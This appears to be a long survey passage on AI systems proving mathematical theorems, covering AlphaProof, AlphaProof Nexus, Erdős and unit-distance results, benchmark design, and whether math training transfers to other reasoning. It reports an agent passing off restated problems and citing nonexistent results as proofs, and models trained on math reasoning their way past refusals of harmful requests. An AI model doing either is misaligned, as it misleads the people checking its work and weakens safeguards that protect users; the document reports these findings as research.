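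Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gained more control in *INT* by generating the theorems. Their program can produce unlimited inequalities and can be used to test six kinds of generalisation. They compared transformers with graph neural networks, which receive a formula as a network of connected parts instead of a sequence. The transformers lost more accuracy when the test theorems differed from the training theorems, but they still proved more theorems than the graph neural networks on most tests.

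A design whose success rate drops more on unfamiliar theorems can still prove more of them, as when one design falls from 90% to 70% and another from 65% to 60%. Adding a tree search, which explores several possible continuations of a proof before choosing one, also helped with new theorems. When a network fails without search, it may therefore have ranked the right step second or third rather than missed it entirely.

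Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, test composition. They start from elementary inequalities and change them by duplicating the variables, rewriting the algebra or combining several steps. For example, duplicating the variables in x² + y² ≥ 2xy could give

x² + y² + z² + w² ≥ 2xy + 2zw.

A person who can prove the original sees that this is the sum of two copies of it, one in x and y and one in z and w. The provers of the time could handle basic inequalities but did poorly on the changed versions.

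All the models did poorly even when the prompt contained formal proofs of the separate parts and they had only to recognise the parts and join them. Neither missing knowledge nor a slow tactic is therefore a sufficient explanation, though provers often leave inequalities to an automatic Lean tactic that may handle two variables but run out of time with four. Other models failed on chained problems in a similar way. The test dates from May 2025, and a year later a general language model connected to Lean was proving open conjectures, which takes much more composition than adding two inequalities.

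### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, applies the cycle of attempting, checking and training to Lean. Its transformer has 3 billion weights. After pretraining on computer code and mathematical text, it learned from about 300,000 steps in Mathlib's human-written proofs. The next stage needed far more olympiad-style problems than people had translated into Lean, so a Gemini model produced about 80 million Lean versions of about a million problems written in ordinary language.

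Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, so AlphaProof could learn by proving or disproving it, whereas the same errors would ruin a normal set of questions and answers.

In the main RL stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements with a tree search. The transformer suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, while Lean executed the tactics. AlphaProof trained only on proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified. A scheduler favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts. It gave more computation to statements that AlphaProof had failed to solve, and dropped most of those it had mastered. This kept moving the training distribution towards the limit of what the system could do, and made it less likely that every attempt would fail and leave RL with nothing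 to reward.

To keep the test problems out of training, Hubert and colleagues excluded all Lean code from pretraining and filtered the material for translation to remove problems that closely resembled the test questions. They acknowledge that the pretraining text may have included ordinary-language solutions to old competition problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with increasing amounts of computation, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip. The last two rows include the practice on variants described below.

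| Computation per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam, a university competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Large differences between provers may not show up on an easy test. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, solved 88.9% of the school problems but only 5.3% of the Putnam problems.

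The 2024 IMO gave cleaner evidence than past problems because the team stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, though AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved.

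Some of the problems required an answer and a proof. For these, Gemini proposed 500 possible answers and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest problem.

AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, with the most practice, it solved only 20.3% in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Combinatorics may be harder to prove in Lean, but the training problems probably contributed too. In a check on 50 IMO problems, the translator got 81.3% of the algebra problems right but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems, so AlphaProof must have practised on fewer faithful translations of combinatorics problems.

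### Practising on the test problem's neighbours

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains again specifically for that problem. A Gemini model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous statements. A program adds others by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then runs its RL process on the variants and the original problem, and stops when it has proved the original.

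Training on problems chosen for their closeness to the target blurs the line between training and testing. In an ordinary test, the model's weights are fixed before it is given the problem. Here, the weights used in the final proof come from training on these related problems, so each target has its own training distribution. The target is at the centre of that distribution, even if it was far outside the original one.

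This differs from contamination, because nobody supplied a proof of the target or of any variant. Mathematicians also approach hard problems by trying simpler ones, and Hubert and colleagues cite George Pólya's *How to Solve It* as their inspiration. If we treat the whole procedure, including the extra training, as the learner, then the 2024 IMO was a fair test of it on new problems. The competition did not test how far the network had generalised before it saw the problems. The scores after two minutes of search come closer to measuring that.

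It is also hard to tell which part of the system was responsible for a proof. A variant may be the key step of the proof, or a stronger statement from which the target follows directly. Finding such a statement is often the difficult part of a problem, and here Gemini may have supplied it, with examples to imitate from a curated set of 791 problems and variants.

The table also does not show that practice uses computation better than search does. The longest practice used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search and solved 14.6 percentage points more of the IMO problems, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase. Searching beyond 12 hours might not have solved any more problems, in which case practice was essential, but establishing that would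 require a comparison with equal computation.

### General models with a proof checker

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, two systems that wrote their proofs in ordinary language reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train an open model, Nemotron, for the same competition, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each received full marks on five of the six problems. These systems did not depend on Lean to express their solutions, so a formal checker is not essential for proofs at this level. Without one, however, someone has to read the proofs to check whether they are right.

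AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, combines the two approaches by having a general language model write proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions. In the basic one, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof and repeatedly revises it using Lean's error messages. A second version can also pass unfinished parts of a proof to AlphaProof. A third keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, which another Gemini model ranks so that later attempts can build on the best. The full version uses both AlphaProof and the shared collection.

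The team ran the full version on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. One of them concerns two sets of whole numbers, those written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and those written with only 0s and 1s in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The agent proved that the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second have a lower density of zero. This means that for any share, however small, there is a point on the number line below which these sums make up less than that share of the whole numbers. The proof uses powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

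The team then gave the nine solved problems to the simpler versions. The basic version solved all nine, given 100 attempts at each. It cost less than the full version on most of the six problems for which the paper compares costs in detail, but two to five times as much on two of them, including the one about digits. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

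The full version had already solved all nine problems, so the selection favoured it, which makes the basic version's success more impressive. AlphaProof was at a disadvantage because it ran only its tree search, without the practice on variants that it had needed for the hardest olympiad problems. Even so, a specialist trained using years of computing time on 80 million translated problems could not, without that practice, solve problems that a general model with access to Lean could. Training on verified solutions may still be necessary, because Gemini's own training may have included a great deal of it. Outsiders can't check this, so they know less about what was new to Gemini than about what was new to AlphaProof.

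Later work has continued with simple designs. *OEIS Open* (2026) gives a language model Lean, a command line and a text editor, with a budget of usually at most $50 per conjecture. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested another prover, h1, on six of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. h1 proved five, but every attempt at the sixth, the problem about digits, exceeded Lean's time limits. Tsoukalas and colleagues had already published their proofs, so later models may have been trained on them.

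Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. AlphaProof Nexus found valid proofs for two Erdős problems whose formal statements used the wrong notion of density, and had to solve both again after the team corrected the wording. For the integer sequences, the team made the agent first prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms.

The failed attempts show why checking matters so much for a system that learns from its own work. In a sample of these, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved intermediate claim that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when prompted not to. In others, it relied on nonexistent results that it described as established in the literature. Lean accepted none of these as finished proofs. A system that trained on its own unchecked arguments could have learned to treat restating a problem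 as a way to solve it.

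## Open problems: when no solution exists to copy

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems that had no known solutions to copy, but a new proof may still use only methods from the literature. People disagree about whether combining known methods in a new way counts as reasoning beyond the training data.

An open problem rules out copying only if no solution has already been published. Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and some had answers in papers that nobody had connected with his list. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who also runs a research group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that many of the early AI "solutions" to Erdős problems consisted of noticing that the literature already contained an answer.

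In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom adopt a spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to genuine research. It is often hard to tell where a given solution lies. Tao also warned that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much human help the model had.

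### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. In 1946 Erdős did better by keeping the grid but choosing a longer distance as the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances.

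The best distances come from primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, these primes split into two factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Taking one factor from each pair gives different points at the same distance from the origin:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i,

where 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65. Each further prime doubles the number of choices. But each is also larger than the last, so the distance grows and the grid has to grow with it. Erdős's grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c, and this exponent sinks towards 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts agreed.

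The model's construction does this by keeping the primes fixed and enlarging the number system instead, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The numbers a + bi form a system of degree 2, because each consists of two ordinary numbers. In a suitable system of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᶠ combinations without any larger primes.

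These factors are often ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, rather than single numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, h, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. At least 2ᶠ/h of the combinations must share a class, and the proof uses these to obtain many numbers at distance 1 from zero. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose.

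Normally h grows so fast with the degree that it cancels the gain, and the system's numbers also spread out. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich gives an infinite tower of number systems in which both effects stay limited. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already shown that infinitely many primes can split completely throughout such a tower.

The numbers in each system form a regular lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction takes the lattice points within a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of n points in the plane. The set has at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs at unit distance, where B is larger than A and both stay fixed as f grows. The number of pairs is therefore at least n to the power log B / log A. If A were 100 and B were 110, this exponent would be about 1.02. In the example that Alon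 and colleagues work out, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

### How much of the proof was new

Other mathematicians had used the same towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres, where it is natural to work with points in many dimensions. Using number systems of ever higher degree to place points in a plane was new. In his comments on the proof, Will Sawin explains that this was hard to find because the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives the same bound as before in any fixed number system, so there was no sign that a larger system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had considered increasing the degree, but he found it daunting and says that such attempts often fail.

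The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex tool to improve the write-up. According to Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, most of it was a search for a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, says that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory of towers. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who commented on the proof could have found a counterexample with similar effort if they had looked for one together, but they had no reason to.

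These comments support the view that the model combined known tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But several of the experts called the proof ingenious, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious after reading it.

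### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map changes no areas, and another polynomial map, from (x, y) to (x − y², y), reverses it. The conjecture said that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it changes small areas or volumes, is a nonzero constant. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

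In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute doesn't affect the proof, but it shows that the source of the main idea can be unclear even when nobody has published a solution. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that doesn't require an outside force, which they produced with extensive help from AI.

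On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

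One of the manuscripts concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had known that these zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, but could exclude only a thin, narrowing region at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8, which ruled out a quarter of the strip. OpenAI says that this proof did not come from its standard procedure.

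Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because this proof was a collaboration, the unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

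### Problems chosen before the test

A fixed set of problems can give a success rate, but announcements of famous results can't unless the developer also lists the failures. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses research problems whose authors have kept their solutions private. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers first tried the problems on several public models and discarded one that a model immediately reduced to a published result. None of these public models solved any of the final ten.

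The four systems then had 24 hours to work without human help. At least two experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On three problems, systems produced arguments that differed from the human solutions. One of these, a correct proof about the long-run behaviour of a random process, took a novel approach that impressed the referees.

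Another problem gives clear evidence of systems adapting an existing proof. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, proving a theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof, he rewrote the question so that the published theorem no longer applied directly. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his earlier proof. Several submitted solutions reused his terminology, and even his labels, without citing him.

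The systems did best when a problem resembled a result in the literature. Translating Schwartz's proof still took more than copying, because its steps concerned smooth surfaces and the new problem allowed maps that stretch and shrink triangles. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The result shows that the systems could adapt a method, but provides no evidence that they could have invented it.

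In the third batch, in October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems, and every problem was solved by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026). A system built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring both changed. For the same reason, the increase in the best score from seven to nine doesn't precisely measure improvement.

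The choice of problems matters even more when they are open. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each model had to produce a Lean proof or disproof on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. The same model solved seven of the ten problems in the third First Proof batch. First Proof uses problems that people have already solved in a few pages, while the Erdős set contains only problems that both people and earlier AI systems had failed to solve.

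### Two hundred random conjectures

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics papers. They drew 200 papers at random, which avoids choosing problems for their difficulty or known solutions, and took one conjecture from each. They then gave the conjectures to three models, from weakest to strongest. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts.

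| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed review by another copy of the model that wrote them. Jenne and colleagues warn that the 84% is not the share of problems solved. A copy may miss the same errors as the original, and no experts checked the results.

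They also had the reviewing model rate how new each counterexample was. About 60% of the approved counterexamples from the first two rounds were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. Some were as simple as a ring of five points joined by lines. In the third round, the model rated five of the six counterexamples as non-trivial modifications of known objects.

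Many of the easy counterexamples probably exploited badly worded conjectures. In one case, the model's answer was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture may have been meant to exclude. Nine of the proposed proofs were of conjectures that a later paper had already settled, although three of the nine gave an independent argument.

The sample therefore suggests that standard examples and known results account for much of what models achieve on ordinary conjectures. Such conjectures may also be much easier to resolve than a question that has been open for 80 years, because mathematicians often end a paper with a statement they have barely tried to prove.

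### The recombination argument

Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in a *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that AI systems were still mostly "rehashing techniques" from the literature. Sceptics can use this observation to argue that the models do not generalise reasoning beyond their training data.

1. A language model takes its mathematical methods from its training data.
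2. Its solutions to open problems combine these methods in new ways but contain no new method.
3. A solver with wide knowledge can find new combinations by making many attempts, without a deep understanding of the problem.
4. Some problems need a new method.
5. Success on open problems is therefore no evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind.

The first premise fits pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, which can strengthen an approach that no text describes. Outsiders don't know how much the models that produced these proofs learned this way.

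The unit distance proof and Schwartz's problem provide good evidence for the second premise, but other cases are less clear. Castelvecchi describes how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability. ChatGPT's proof kept the original formulation, and its strategy surprised them. The zeta function manuscript from October makes two existing methods compatible, but it also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. Mathematicians have no exact rule for when an adapted method becomes a new one.

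The third premise holds for some combinations and not for others. In his comments on the unit distance proof, published by Alon and colleagues, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hint is k bits long, someone without it could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hint. A ten-bit hint is one of 1,024 possibilities, which a patient solver can try in turn. A 40-bit hint is one of about a trillion.

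Gowers thinks an expert would have needed fairly short hints to solve the unit distance problem, including to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that an expert would have needed much longer hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related result about the number of distinct distances between points, because it used several surprising ideas. Gowers admits these are rough guesses, but comparing hints in this way makes the vague distinction between combining and inventing a matter of degree.

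A common reply to the argument is that human proofs also recombine known ideas, so if this counts as research when people do it, it should also count when a model does it. For example, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov solved one of First Proof's problems, about weighted sums of random events, mainly by noticing its connection to a conjecture that was almost 40 years old. They then applied another mathematician's partial result on that conjecture.

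The reply refutes the claim that recombination is not reasoning, but it does not refute the fifth step. People have sometimes found proofs that would need very long hints, and examples with short hints don't show that a model can find such proofs.

Combining known methods in new ways is compositional generalisation, which many smaller models failed at even with two or three operations. If the second premise is true, the models that solve open problems can do this in far more complex mathematics, so the argument's supporters may be conceding more than they intend.

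### Gowers on examples and search

Gowers developed the argument further in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observes that the most famous results from language models up to then were almost all examples or counterexamples. They include the unit distance disproof, the Jacobian counterexample and one of OpenAI's ten solutions, the first construction of a non-sofic group, which is a group that finite permutations can't approximate.

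He doubts that models have any special talent for statements of the form "there is an object with this property". Many theorems have that form when written out in full. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which formally means that there is some N beyond which this always holds. Nobody would call it an example, because the hard part is proving something about every large odd number, not finding N.

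Gowers proposes instead that models benefit from wide knowledge and from being able to make many unsuccessful attempts quickly. Some ways of finding examples, such as going through a stock of standard objects or choosing an object at random, suit these strengths. Others require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". One such method is to start with an almost unspecified object and work out step by step which properties it needs.

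This sense of which steps to try helps much more than a faster computer when the search is deep. If each step offers ten plausible options, there are a million possible six-step sequences and 10²⁰ possible 20-step sequences. A mathematician who can immediately discard eight of the ten options at each step has only about a million 20-step sequences to try.

Models may have trouble acquiring this judgement because published proofs leave out the dead ends and the reasons for abandoning them, so a model that learns from papers sees few examples of good and bad directions. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced the question to a narrower one, sometimes five times without obvious progress. He accepts that people, too, learn research mainly by doing it rather than from papers. Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn by doing, but if it rewards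 only the final solution, a model that can run long searches has little incentive to avoid dead ends. Gowers therefore suggests penalising dead ends as well.

Gowers would accept a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as a sign that models had overcome this limit. In the card game Set, each of 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in each feature. The cap-set problem asks how many cards we can lay out without any such trio as the number of features, n, grows. Earlier upper bounds were only slightly better than 3ⁿ/n, and the new proof reduced this to about 2.756ⁿ. Its method was unlike anything Gowers had considered, and other mathematicians quickly applied it to other problems.

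Even for this proof, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt adapted a method that Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had published only days earlier for a similar problem. The result was exceptional because the method was so unexpected and useful. Gowers's test therefore doesn't require a proof with no precedents.

### A universal theorem

Gowers's description of the results was out of date within months. Only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release involved counterexamples, and proving the Riemann hypothesis meant ruling out exceptions among all the zeros of the zeta function. The tendency to succeed with examples in the first eight months of 2026 therefore did not reflect a lasting limit on the kinds of statement that AI could help to prove.

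His explanation is harder to test against the Riemann proof. Alpöge guided the approach, and Gowers expected people to have an advantage in choosing an approach. We would need to know how much of a hint Alpöge gave before Claude took over. The proof's length doesn't settle the matter. The original had 17 million lines, but a version produced five days later needed only 76,000, so most of the original lines can't have represented separate ideas.

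The cap-set test also depends on what mathematicians later do with a proof. By early December, they had only had two weeks to study this proof and look for other uses of its methods.

Gowers suggests a more controlled experiment, in which researchers would give a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models trained on only part of the mathematical literature. If such a model produced a surprising idea, it would be easier to rule out that it had copied the idea from a paper. Researchers could then check whether the problems it failed to solve were the ones that needed the most selective search.

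## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other reasoning

A model that invented surprising methods in mathematics might still reason badly about a contract or a diagnosis. But people draw general conclusions about models' reasoning from their mathematical results, whether those results are good or bad.

One argument starts from failure. The model can't add 50-digit numbers, so it doesn't reason. This assumes that

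- the model failed because it lacks an ability, and not because it had too little computation or misread the question, and
- reasoning about other subjects needs the same ability.

The opposite argument starts from success. The model proves hard theorems, so it can reason about anything. This assumes that

- the proofs came from reasoning and not from recall,
- the same ability works on other subjects, and
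- the model has whatever else those subjects require, such as facts about the law.

Many people argue well but are bad at arithmetic, so the assumption that mathematical ability carries over to other reasoning needs evidence. Researchers can test it by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring whether the model improves at other tasks.

### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

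Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most models that did well in mathematics had not made matching gains in other areas. Models tuned by reinforcement learning carried more of their gains over to those areas than models tuned by imitating written solutions.

These models differed in many other ways, so the team also trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model, including long chains of thought, and the other learned by RL from its own attempts. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

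| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The 51.0% is the average of the four scores in the paper, which mistakenly gives 60.0%. Much of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning test, where scores rose from 10.7% to 68.6% after imitation and to 65.4% after RL. On the other three tests, which cover science, code and healthcare, the average rose by only 1 point after imitation and by about 10 after RL.

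This is hard to see from the team's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. A third model, trained to imitate solutions without long chains of thought, has an index of 742%, compared with 80% for the RL model. Its index is so high because it improved very little in mathematics, from about 28% to 32%, while its planning score rose more than sixfold.

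The lower scores after imitation training are also hard to interpret as lost ability. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the model's score fell from 10.0% to 1.7%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. When the team asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model's predictions changed at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the RL model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are suited to a long calculation.

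The 2026 ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* describes the mechanism more precisely. The key factor is whether the model trains on its own outputs, whichever method supplies the training signal. These outputs are already likely under the model's current weights, so learning from them changes its other behaviour less. This explains why RL preserves existing abilities, but it is a weaker explanation of why new ones appear.

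### A number game that improved science scores

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the imitating models had not trained for long enough. They reproduced the weak transfer with one pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions. With eight passes, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting level.

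With the number of training steps fixed, repeating a small set of solutions worked better than using a larger set once. A model trained on 2,500 solutions eight times each scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for one trained on 20,000 solutions once.

The team then varied what the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, imitated.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | Following instructions |
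|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long chains of thought | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, final steps only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems, solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long chains of thought | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown row is the most informative because the game requires only the four basic operations. Training on it can't have taught the model any science, yet the science score rose by 9 points. The model must have picked up something more general, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Ren and colleagues found little or no such benefit in weaker models, some of which learned to write at length without becoming more accurate. A strong base model may already have the knowledge and need only the habit of working through a problem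 before answering. That fits the evidence that RL on mathematics mainly teaches a model which approach to take.

Training on mathematics also changed how the model reasoned about requests it should refuse. After training with long chains of thought, 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests contained reasoning that justified answering, for example by calling the request educational. The figure was 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the final steps alone. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat a refusal as another obstacle to work around.

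### From mathematics to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL-trained models with their predecessors on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the areas each model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

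In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems from one area at a time. Training on mathematics raised scores in mathematics and code but lowered them in knowledge-intensive subjects. They conclude that gains from reinforcement learning carry over only to areas with similar patterns of reasoning.

In the same study, the model trained on knowledge-intensive questions also got worse at them, although it improved in mathematics. The failure of mathematics training to help with these questions is therefore weak evidence about whether mathematical reasoning carries over. The questions depend on facts, which a small model may lack and which RL doesn't supply.

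Some of the scores may not measure reasoning. The questions in PubMedQA are about medical research and have the answer yes, no or maybe, so random guessing should get about a third right. One model in the comparison scored 3.3% before RL and 1.3% after, probably because it rarely gave a usable answer.

Hu and colleagues also describe the lack of transfer as inherent to RL, whatever the base model, but when they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. This gain is small but statistically significant, whereas the main experiment found a 1.8-point loss. Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), looped language models trained only on MATH problems did better on every non-mathematical benchmark tested when the training used a variant of RL instead of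 standard RL.

Models may transfer particular methods of reasoning rather than mathematical ability in general. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. One method was the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two. It can be used in number theory to show that among any six whole numbers, two leave the same remainder when divided by 5, and in geometry to show that among any five points in a 2 × 2 square, two are at most √2 apart, because one of the four unit squares must contain two of them. Solutions with the same method helped more than solutions on the same topic in all 40 comparisons, across five base models.

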